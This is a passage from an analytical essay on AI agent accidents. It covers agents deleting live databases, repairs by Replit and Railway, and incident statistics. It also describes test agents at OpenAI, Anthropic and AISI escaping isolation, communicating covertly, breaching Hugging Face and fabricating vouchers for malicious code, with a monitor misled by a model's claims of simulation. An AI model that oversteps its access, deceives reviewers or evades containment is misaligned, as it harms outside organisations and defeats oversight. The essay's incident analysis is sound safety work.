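Compensation can also cause new problems, because each offsetting action is itself an external effect that may need permission and may fail. For comparison, Perera and colleagues ran an earlier system called SagaLLM, after repairing its code to make it work. In one simulation without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. With real bookings, these could have been cancellations.

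Holding an action back is safer than trying to undo it afterward. Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts actions by how reversible they are. In their example of a holiday booking, the flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the confirmation email once it is sent. Atomix lets the agent make the reservations immediately but holds the email until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

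In tests, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. In another test, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind. That was hardly better than a simpler method that replays the work from a checkpoint, which finished 16. Atomix's main advantage is therefore with irreversible actions, and it depends on someone labelling them correctly.

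Both systems are designed mainly for tasks that fail partway through. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club issued deletion commands that worked, so no error would have set off a recovery. The bookshop's sixty cancellation notices would probably have gone out as well, because the task had finished without an error.

Hapuarachchi found tests of compensation in three of the 12 research prototypes, but none of the harnesses or long-running agent programs offered it for an agent's external effects. Two of these programs, Langflow and Letta, only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Hapuarachchi co-authored RAC and so has some stake in the idea, but anyone can check the finding against the public documentation it is based on.

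One likely reason for the gap is that a harness can copy a file on its own, but it can cancel a booking only if the airline provides a way. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that most outside services are designed for requests at a human pace, "infrequent, deliberate, and mostly correct", whereas agents send many at once and later abandon some of them. It proposes that services treat an agent's changes as provisional until someone confirms them. When several agents work together, reversing one agent's action may require coordination with others that have since acted on it, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

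Some companies sell recovery tools separately from the harness. In August 2025 the data-protection company Rubrik introduced Agent Rewind, which tracks agents' actions and can roll them back (*Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes*, Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2025). But even a good rollback tool can't reverse a payment or booking without the bank's or airline's cooperation. Harnesses mostly try to prevent harmful external effects through sandboxes and approval prompts, but many experienced users have turned the prompts off.

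## How fast faults are fixed and whether they return

The companies behind the best-known agent accidents changed their products quickly, sometimes within days, but agents on other companies' products then made very similar mistakes. So the optimist's claim that "people fix the fault" could mean that they fix one system or that they eliminate that kind of failure. The bookshop's programmer fixed the fault in one shop when she took the production password out of a settings file. Eliminating that kind of failure would require preventing agents from picking up production passwords in any shop.

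### What Replit, Railway and Amazon changed

After an accident, a company can change the model, the harness, the infrastructure the agent works on (such as databases and permissions), or only the rules and advice it gives to people.

| Company | Change | How soon | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate databases for development and live use | Announced within 72 hours | Infrastructure |
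| Replit | A planning-only mode; access to Replit's own documentation for the agent | Announced within 72 hours | Harness |
| Railway | A 48-hour delay on deletion commands that programs send directly | Within about a week | Infrastructure |
| AWS | Peer review for access to production | Described two months after the outage | Rules for staff |
| Amazon's shopping site | Two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems, for 90 days | Soon after the outages | Rules for staff |
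| Amazon's shopping site | Updated internal guidance | Within about a week | Advice |

Replit addressed the cause most directly, which was that development work and the live site shared a database. According to Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr, Replit now automatically creates separate databases for the two and restricts the agent to the development one by default. Replit also promised to move existing applications to this setup without requiring any work from their owners.

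Lemkin still did not get a freeze the agent could not break, although he had asked for one eleven times in capital letters. The planning-only mode partly meets this need by letting a user discuss a project with the agent while it can't change anything. SaaStr concluded that enforcing a real freeze remained a problem on every platform of this kind.

Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the direct command that the PocketOS agent had used and to the deletion of backups. It did less about the agent's token. Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or project. The process for creating a token did not make the difference obvious, and Railway promised only to review that process. Railway also has a feature called Guardrails that lets a team's administrators forbid certain actions, but at the time its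 only two settings concerned exposing services to the internet.

Abdelwahab wrote that the problem "can't happen moving forward", which seems right for the command the agent had used. But in May other Railway customers lost data by wiping a volume and by running a command inside a working database, and the delay didn't apply to either action.

Railway closed the gap within days of a complaint that went viral, but one of its employees had already described the gap to another customer before the PocketOS deletion. Measuring the repair time from the deletion therefore makes Railway look faster than it was.

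Amazon's changes are harder to judge. Amazon says it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" and other, unnamed safeguards after the Cost Explorer outage. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions, so a rule that covers only engineers might not prevent a similar outage.

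Accounts differ on what Amazon did about its shopping site. Fortune reported that Dave Treadwell's email to staff mentioned requiring more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" under which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews. These accounts could all be true if the reset applied to every change, whether or not AI was involved, in which case Amazon strengthened review for only three months.

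Amazon blames the December outage on a role with too many permissions, and one of the March outages on systems that let a mistake spread. Both faults let one person's error do too much damage. That March outage came only weeks after AWS described its new safeguards, so a fix in one division may do little for another, even within the same company.

None of these changes altered a model. Replit's customers are safer because the agent now works on a separate database, but when Wang and colleagues recreated the Replit accident more than a year later, current models still often wiped the live records.

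### The same mistake elsewhere

The prominent deletions from July 2025 to November 2026 are a rough test of whether repairs spread. This list excludes the deletion of the television season, because the broadcaster blamed human error, and the Antigravity deletion, because its date is unclear.

| Date | Agent and setting | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit's agent | Development work and the live site shared a database |
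| February 2026 | Claude Code with Terraform, on AWS | The agent was meant to delete duplicates and destroyed the live platform |
| April 2026 | Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, on Railway | Work on a test system deleted the live database |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with Prisma | The agent named the live database as a scratch copy |
| August 2026 | Claude, on a developer's files | The agent deleted a 700 GB home folder |
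| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, on a developer's files | The agent took the home folder for a temporary backup |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, on a developer's files | A clean-up of copies also deleted the originals |
| November 2026 | Claude, on a professor's files | The agent deleted notes it was meant to renumber |

In all four database cases, the agent was supposed to be working on something other than the live data, but nothing prevented it from reaching that data. Replit dealt with this problem in July 2025. Nine months later an agent in Cursor made a similar mistake on Railway, and a year later an agent running Claude Opus 5 made one while using Prisma, a tool programmers use to manage databases.

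The July 2026 Opus 5 case repeats the Replit failure more closely than the PocketOS case does. The agent could use the live database as if it were disposable, and Antipov treats the loss as a lesson about the danger of unlimited permissions. PocketOS already had a separate test system, and the agent there reached production with a token it found in a file, so copying Replit's separation of databases would not have been enough without a narrower token.

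None of the later deletions on the list happened on Replit. That is some evidence that its fix held, though a short list of famous cases would miss most failures.

Agents have also repeatedly deleted people's home folders, which hold most of a user's own files. Zhong and colleagues' case of the file named "~" dates from March 2026 or earlier. The August cases had other causes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent wiped the folder while trying to undo an earlier error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the 700 GB deletion happened while a developer was testing safeguards against deletion. Anthropic's software had automatically switched the session to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed. If it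 did, switching models mid-session can bring back a fault that the newer model no longer has.

From August onwards, every deletion on the list involved someone's own files, not a hosted database. This may mean that hosting companies' repairs are working, or it may equally reflect what reporters found interesting that autumn, and eight cases are too few to tell. Either way, a hosting company can't add a 48-hour delay to a folder on a customer's laptop, so that protection has to come from the harness or the operating system.

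Anthropic's models were involved in all seven deletions after Replit's. The mistakes continued through several model versions and occurred in different harnesses. The list is not evidence that Anthropic's models are worse than others, since their popularity with programmers could explain their share of the deletions. It also doesn't show that agents are failing more often, because complaints per message fell over much of the same period.

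### The Agent Incident Registry

A proper test would use a catalogue of incidents, and the Agent Incident Registry is the obvious choice. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates, all of events made public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a source, a supporting word-for-word quotation and a permanent number. The team set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source.

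Besides separating realized harm from demonstrated capability, the registry records how each event became public, and this almost determines whether it involved harm:

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

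The registry also separates events in which the AI acted (380 records) from those in which it was the target (69) or a person acted on its output (36). Two more records concern only text that someone drew out of a model. Among records of generative AI systems that acted themselves, 54% of those on fully autonomous systems involve harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to autonomy, since most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations.

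One person made or settled the original labels. A second person checked all 487 but could see the first person's answers, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest: their employer sells security products for agents.

The study's subtitle is *Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures*, but it reports no rate of repetition. Calculating one would require knowing when each company fixed a fault, which later events count as the same fault, and how much people used the product in between. The registry has a field for remedies but no figures on use. None of its 487 records includes the agent's tool permissions, and there is too little information to analyse whether damage could be reversed. Someone could start by using the registry to find cases that resemble Replit's.

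The study helps explain why old failures might survive a company's tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent tests, each triggered by an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could pass them all and still delete a live database it mistook for a test copy, because that mistake doesn't involve an attacker.

### Counting repeats in one project

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, one developer counted repeats among 118 agent failures, nearly all from six weeks of work on a personal collection of documents and small programs. The same kind of failure returned after the fix in 39 cases and did not return in eight. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because less than a week had passed since the fix.

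At least 33% of the failures came back, and 83% of those with a known outcome did. The higher figure is biased upward because a repeat counted as soon as it happened, while a fix had to hold for seven days to count as a success. In 57 cases, the developer corrected only the affected document and didn't add a rule or check that might prevent a repeat. Most of the failures were minor, such as outdated documentation. Of the six destructive or risky actions, one was followed by another failure of the same kind, one wasn't, and the outcomes of the other four are unknown.

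The outdated documentation, for example, was fixed one case at a time. Each new automatic check caught one form of the problem, and a different form appeared within one to nine days.

The developer then replayed five old failures with and without their fixes, three times each way, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four, the old failure did not occur even without its fix. This suggests that a newer model may stop making some mistakes without specific fixes. The remaining failure, an outdated count in the documentation, came back without its automatic check, and the check stopped it every time. However, three runs can easily miss a mistake that happens one time in ten, and Wang and colleagues' results show that newer models can still cause accidents like the one at Replit.

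### Who gets the repair

The optimist's best reply to the list of repeated deletions is that good repairs work regardless of the agent. Railway's 48-hour delay works the same way whichever model sends the command, including future models. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, likewise argues that the catastrophic deletions are failures of tools and not really of agents. Madden was announcing version 8 of Prisma, which has no command for resetting a database and no "shadow database", the scratch copy behind the Opus 5 deletion.

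This is a strong argument, but the fix only protects people who have upgraded. Madden published the post on 30 July 2026, the same day that Antipov reported the Opus 5 deletion. The developer in that case was presumably using an older version of Prisma.

How many people a repair reaches depends a good deal on who has to act. Railway's delay automatically covers all its customers, and Replit's separate databases automatically cover new applications. SaaStr reports Replit's promise to move older applications but does not say how many have moved. Prisma's users have to upgrade, and Railway's customers have to choose narrower tokens themselves. Abdelwahab does not mention cancelling customers' existing account-wide tokens. Replit's and Railway's repairs do not help customers of other hosting companies.

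Evidence on what users do after reading about an accident is mostly anecdotal. After the PocketOS deletion, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change its infrastructure. One customer replied that they had added a separate backup after reading about the case, which is the kind of learning Narayanan and Kapoor expect from viral accidents. Another reply said people should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file, "like this guy did". The PocketOS founder had not realised what his key could do, so other customers may be equally sure that the warning doesn't apply to them.

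Many programmers respond to an agent's mistakes by writing it new instructions. In a survey cited in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, 78% of 99 practitioners said they had changed their rule files to correct AI errors, most often by adding prohibitions. But other studies cited there found relatively few security or safety rules in these files. Written rules are also weaker than automatic checks. In one cited experiment, turning instructions into checks that a program runs raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

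Wang and colleagues found a more effective kind of advice, a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would delete the production database. This lowered harm for all five models they tried, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%, and repeating a general rule did not prevent most of the harm either. However, somebody must already know about the hazard to write the warning.

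Known accidents can at least become tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that a company could rerun their replications on a new model for between $0.54 and $47 to see whether it makes a mistake that earlier models avoided. At that price, cost is a poor reason to release a model without checking it against the Replit accident. The researchers have released the replications and sent the results to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

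Companies can only learn from accidents they hear about. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a framework for reporting agent incidents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Only participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong.

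## Test agents that entered other organisations' systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed accidents of their own without waiting for such a framework. All three had been testing how well agents could hack into practice targets. At OpenAI and Anthropic, models under test got past the isolation meant to contain them, and agents at all three organisations acted against real companies or people.

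The optimist's argument leaves out people who use agents to attack others, but these cases belong in it because the testers were doing legitimate work and nobody had asked an agent to attack an outsider. However, the testers had told the agents to attack something, which is unusual work for an agent. The cases are therefore evidence of how far an error can spread and how long it can go unnoticed, but not of how often agents enter other organisations' systems in ordinary use.

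### From May to July at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May. By 12 May, agents that should have worked separately had begun leaving messages for each other, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw examples of both in late May.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff linked the activity to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. The security team shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

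They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. According to OpenAI's report, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

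On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, and staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, so the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

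### What the agents reached

| Whose systems | Affected | Not affected, as far as the companies know |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 servers, with full control of at least one machine; credentials; four private code repositories; some private datasets | Public models, datasets and hosted applications; published software |
| OpenAI | An internal software service, which went offline; a research cluster, where agents gained administrator access | Customer data; products and their availability |
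| Other services | Four user accounts on four services | The services themselves |

Neither company has reported that Hugging Face permanently lost data or had to close its site. Its losses were mostly private information and staff time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and advised users to replace their access tokens. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

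The copying of private data is an external effect, though, so restoring a backup cannot reverse it. OpenAI's report says that one agent downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account, and that others put private data in publicly readable datasets.

The right-hand column of the table also depends on the quality of the records. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left. The main outline of the event is still fairly reliable, because two companies with different interests reconstructed it and their evidence matched.

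The agents could probably have done much more damage. They had full control of a production machine and had shown they could change parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. But Forlini reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

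This supports the premise that losses have been small, but Hugging Face's safeguards were only part of the reason. The company detected and removed the agents. Before that, the data survived partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test, and deleting things would not have helped them. The PocketOS agent had much narrower access but deleted a whole database.

Hugging Face used AI to sort through the agents' actions in hours instead of days, but the first commercial models it tried refused much of the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. A company without the equipment or expertise to do that might have taken longer to recover.

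### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

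The search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic reports in its later assessment that it then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The losses in each case were modest:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** entered a company's live database, which held several hundred rows of data.
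- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, and then entered a security company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's private information.

In July, Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to the database in the first case. Its later assessment added that the model had downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. The July account had therefore understated the damage, unlike early reports of the database deletions, which had mostly overstated the losses.

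Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and that the cases were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now says the models discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and pursued their task recklessly.

The research model stopped once it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. In the January case, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the session, but the command to do that didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. If the command had worked, the outside organisation might not have been affected at all.

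### Ten of 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies unsanctioned action in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also set the task up wrongly in some runs, which made it seem impossible to solve within the rules.

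In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the testers stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, so this was closer to a near miss than an incident.

Of the three disclosures, this one best supports the optimistic case. Someone noticed the problem within days, the testers could stop the agents at once, and ordinary code review blocked the worst attempt. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being careful. Its monitoring was also general-purpose, and nobody was watching the exercise as it ran.

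### How long recognition took

| Case | When agents acted | When the testers recognised the problem | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own network | From May 2026 | 19–20 July | About ten weeks |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April 2026 | 24 July | Three to four months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | August | About seven months |
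| AISI's exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | Three days |

These cases count against the premise that someone notices soon. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's days-long intrusion, and OpenAI's timeline later confirmed this. Hugging Face noticed within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed.

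OpenAI had warnings but failed to stop the problem. Staff saw forbidden activity in May, and the June alert worked as intended. The people who saw these signs either didn't understand them or didn't get word to anyone who could act. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

Anthropic's cases, including the intrusions from January and April, came to light only because another company had published an embarrassing account of its own. A list of known agent incidents drawn up in June 2026 would have included none of the cases in the table, although at least two had already happened.

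### Tests without the usual safeguards

The optimist can fairly reply that the testers had reduced the safeguards that protect ordinary customers. They did this on purpose, because a test of what a model can do is less informative if a filter stops it from trying. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

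If these estimates are right, the cases are weak evidence about what happens when a programmer uses Claude Code to fix a website. But the companies made the estimates after the event, when they knew what to look for. Anthropic's closer analysis was also more mixed than its first statement. The cyber filters on one of its newer models would have blocked the three main cases, but Auto Mode would have blocked only two. Monitors that check an agent's recorded reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

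Testing is also a real use of agents, and the companies do a lot of it. Hugging Face and the other victims had no say in whether to reduce the safeguards. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones that anyone can download, to match these abilities soon. People who run such models on their own computers may not add the protections that OpenAI puts around ChatGPT.

Missing product safeguards also don't fully explain why detection was slow. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests. But someone stopped the run on 27 June without a filter. Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of its test records after the fact. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up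 of the test environment, and that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

OpenAI called the event a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no person directed. Its technical report describes it as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Both descriptions can be true, since rare combinations occur more often when people run more tests.

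An AI company has some interest in making its models sound powerful, so the phrase alone is weak evidence. OpenAI's response is stronger evidence that it took the event seriously. It paused one kind of training for models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

### Whether the repairs are enough

OpenAI's first repair, after the outage in early July, lasted about a day once testing resumed, because the team had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and the agents found others. OpenAI has since made broader changes, and now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all tests and training that give tools to its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might have changed the decision in June.

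Anthropic added a check that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen, and asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. In a simulation based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's security therefore still depends heavily on the isolation and monitoring around its models.

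The European Commission's AI Office found the companies' documents insufficient and asked for more information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). That article summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported the Commission's first step on 14 October.

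Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still "assessing" the companies' replies on 6 December.

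Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these tests. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers them. If they are right, the Act would apply to the products, which have the full safeguards, but not to the tests in which agents broke into other organisations' systems.

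## What a record of small losses says about large ones

The known accidents with AI agents are much smaller than the worst accidents with ordinary software. This is one of the better arguments for optimism, because companies kept using databases, automated trading and security software after losses far greater than the PocketOS deletion. The older accidents also show how a loss becomes large, which matters for any forecast that agent failures will stay small.

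### Three larger failures without an agent

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, whose website stores programmers' projects, was trying to repair the standby copy of the company's main database. The repair required emptying the standby's data folder, but the engineer emptied the main server's folder instead. They noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

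GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company struggled to find a usable backup after data was deleted from its database. The nightly backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing, and the mail system had rejected the emails that reported the failures. Staff had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were enough. Luckily, an engineer had taken a snapshot for an unrelated test about six hours before the deletion. Copying it back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost what users had entered in those six hours, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The code in those projects survived because GitLab stored it separately.

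Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost much more money in less time. The US markets regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to late July 2012 in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician installing new software on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges missed one of them. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting started the old code again. After a change in 2005, the old code could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling.

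Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. This left it with billions of dollars in unwanted positions, on which it lost more than $460 million. Staff trying to fix the fault made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old code there too.

The third failure affected the most organisations. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The update required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program had only 20. Trying to read the missing one crashed the program, and because part of the program runs in the core of Windows, the computer crashed too. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), staff withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

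The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows devices, according to Microsoft's figures in Doan and Day (2024), *The worst IT catastrophe ever*. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion in total and that airlines lost an average of $143 million each. Parametrix sells insurance and published the estimate within a week of the update, so the figure is rough.

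| Failure | How long the fault ran | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | A second or two | About 300 GB deleted | About 18 hours offline; six hours of data lost for good |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Knight bore the loss, and its parent merged with another firm within a year |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | 8.5 million devices; an estimated $5.4 billion for large US companies | About 99% of the installed programs back online after ten days |

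AI agents' failures compare well with those of ordinary automation. PocketOS was offline for longer than GitLab, but Railway restored its data. The trading agent that sent cryptocurrency to a stranger lost at most $441,000, about a thousandth of Knight's loss. If companies can accept ordinary automation that occasionally fails as badly as Knight's did, it seems odd to treat a deleted database as a sign that disaster is coming.

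The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the worst accidents from decades of software against those from the first two years or so of widely used agents. It is also less reassuring about the future, because the mistakes behind the software accidents were no worse than the ones agents make. Someone chose the wrong server, missed one machine or miscounted a list. The losses were large because of what the systems were connected to and how fast they acted. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

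CrowdStrike's outage also shows that a quick repair doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. The company corrected the faulty file in 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the new one, so people had to repair them by hand. An optimist who counts only the time until the fault is fixed would leave out the time those repairs took.

### No catastrophe in 20,574 sessions

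The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied contain no failures on the scale of Knight Capital or CrowdStrike. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for estimating how common such failures could still be when a sample contains none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

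Suppose every session has the same chance p of a catastrophe, and that sessions are independent, so a catastrophe in one doesn't change the chance in another. The chance that n sessions all pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. The rule asks how large p can be before a clean record becomes a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is more than about 30.

For 20,574 sessions, the limit is about one catastrophe in 6,860 sessions. At that rate, an assumed ten million sessions would contain some 1,460 catastrophes. Lower rates fit the clean sample too:

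| True rate | Chance of seeing none in 20,574 sessions | Expected number in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 6,860 | 5% | 1,460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 10 |

The sample rules out a catastrophe rate of one in 1,000, but it can hardly distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a million. Over ten million runs, that is the difference between about a hundred catastrophes and about ten.

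The figure of 1,460 is a ceiling, so it would be a mistake to plan as if that many catastrophes were coming. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such ceilings in further calculations can backfire, and recommends starting from what people already know. Standard methods that try to assume no prior knowledge give different estimates. One treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, and its best estimate from this sample is about 490 catastrophes in ten million sessions. Another gives about 240.

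The optimist has a much stronger argument than the one from Tang and colleagues' sample of 20,574 sessions. If an agent had bankrupted a large company or closed a chain of hospitals, the news would very probably have reported it, whoever was running the agent. The clean record therefore covers every session anyone has run, which is far more than the sample. If people have already run ten million sessions without a catastrophe, the ceiling for the next ten million is three catastrophes.

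However long the clean record is, the rule gives a ceiling of three catastrophes for the next stretch of the same length, or thirty if that stretch contains ten times as many sessions. The argument also works only for catastrophes that people notice. Anthropic took about seven months to find an intrusion by one of its agents, so a serious leak of private data could stay out of the news for some time.

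*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In the session study, researchers could find only failures that a programmer complained about, and they followed each one only until the conversation ended.

The sessions weren't independent either. They came from 1,639 projects, and Tang and colleagues found that problems persisted from one session to the next in the same project. At the extreme, if a project's sessions were either all safe or all unsafe, the sample would amount to only 1,639 observations, and the ceiling would be one catastrophe in about 546 projects.

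A larger problem is that the sample probably includes few valuable production systems. The rule of three applies only to sessions like those in the sample, and sessions with access to a hospital's records could be much more dangerous.

### When a few losses outweigh the rest

Real losses come in many sizes, and for some kinds of loss a few enormous cases account for most of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. A simple formula for them is

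P(loss exceeds k times the minimum) = k^(−a),

where the minimum is the smallest loss that counts, and a sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Nobody has measured a for agent failures, so the values 1 and 2 below are only illustrations. If the minimum is $1,000, a loss of a thousand times the minimum is $1 million.

| | If a = 1 | If a = 2 |
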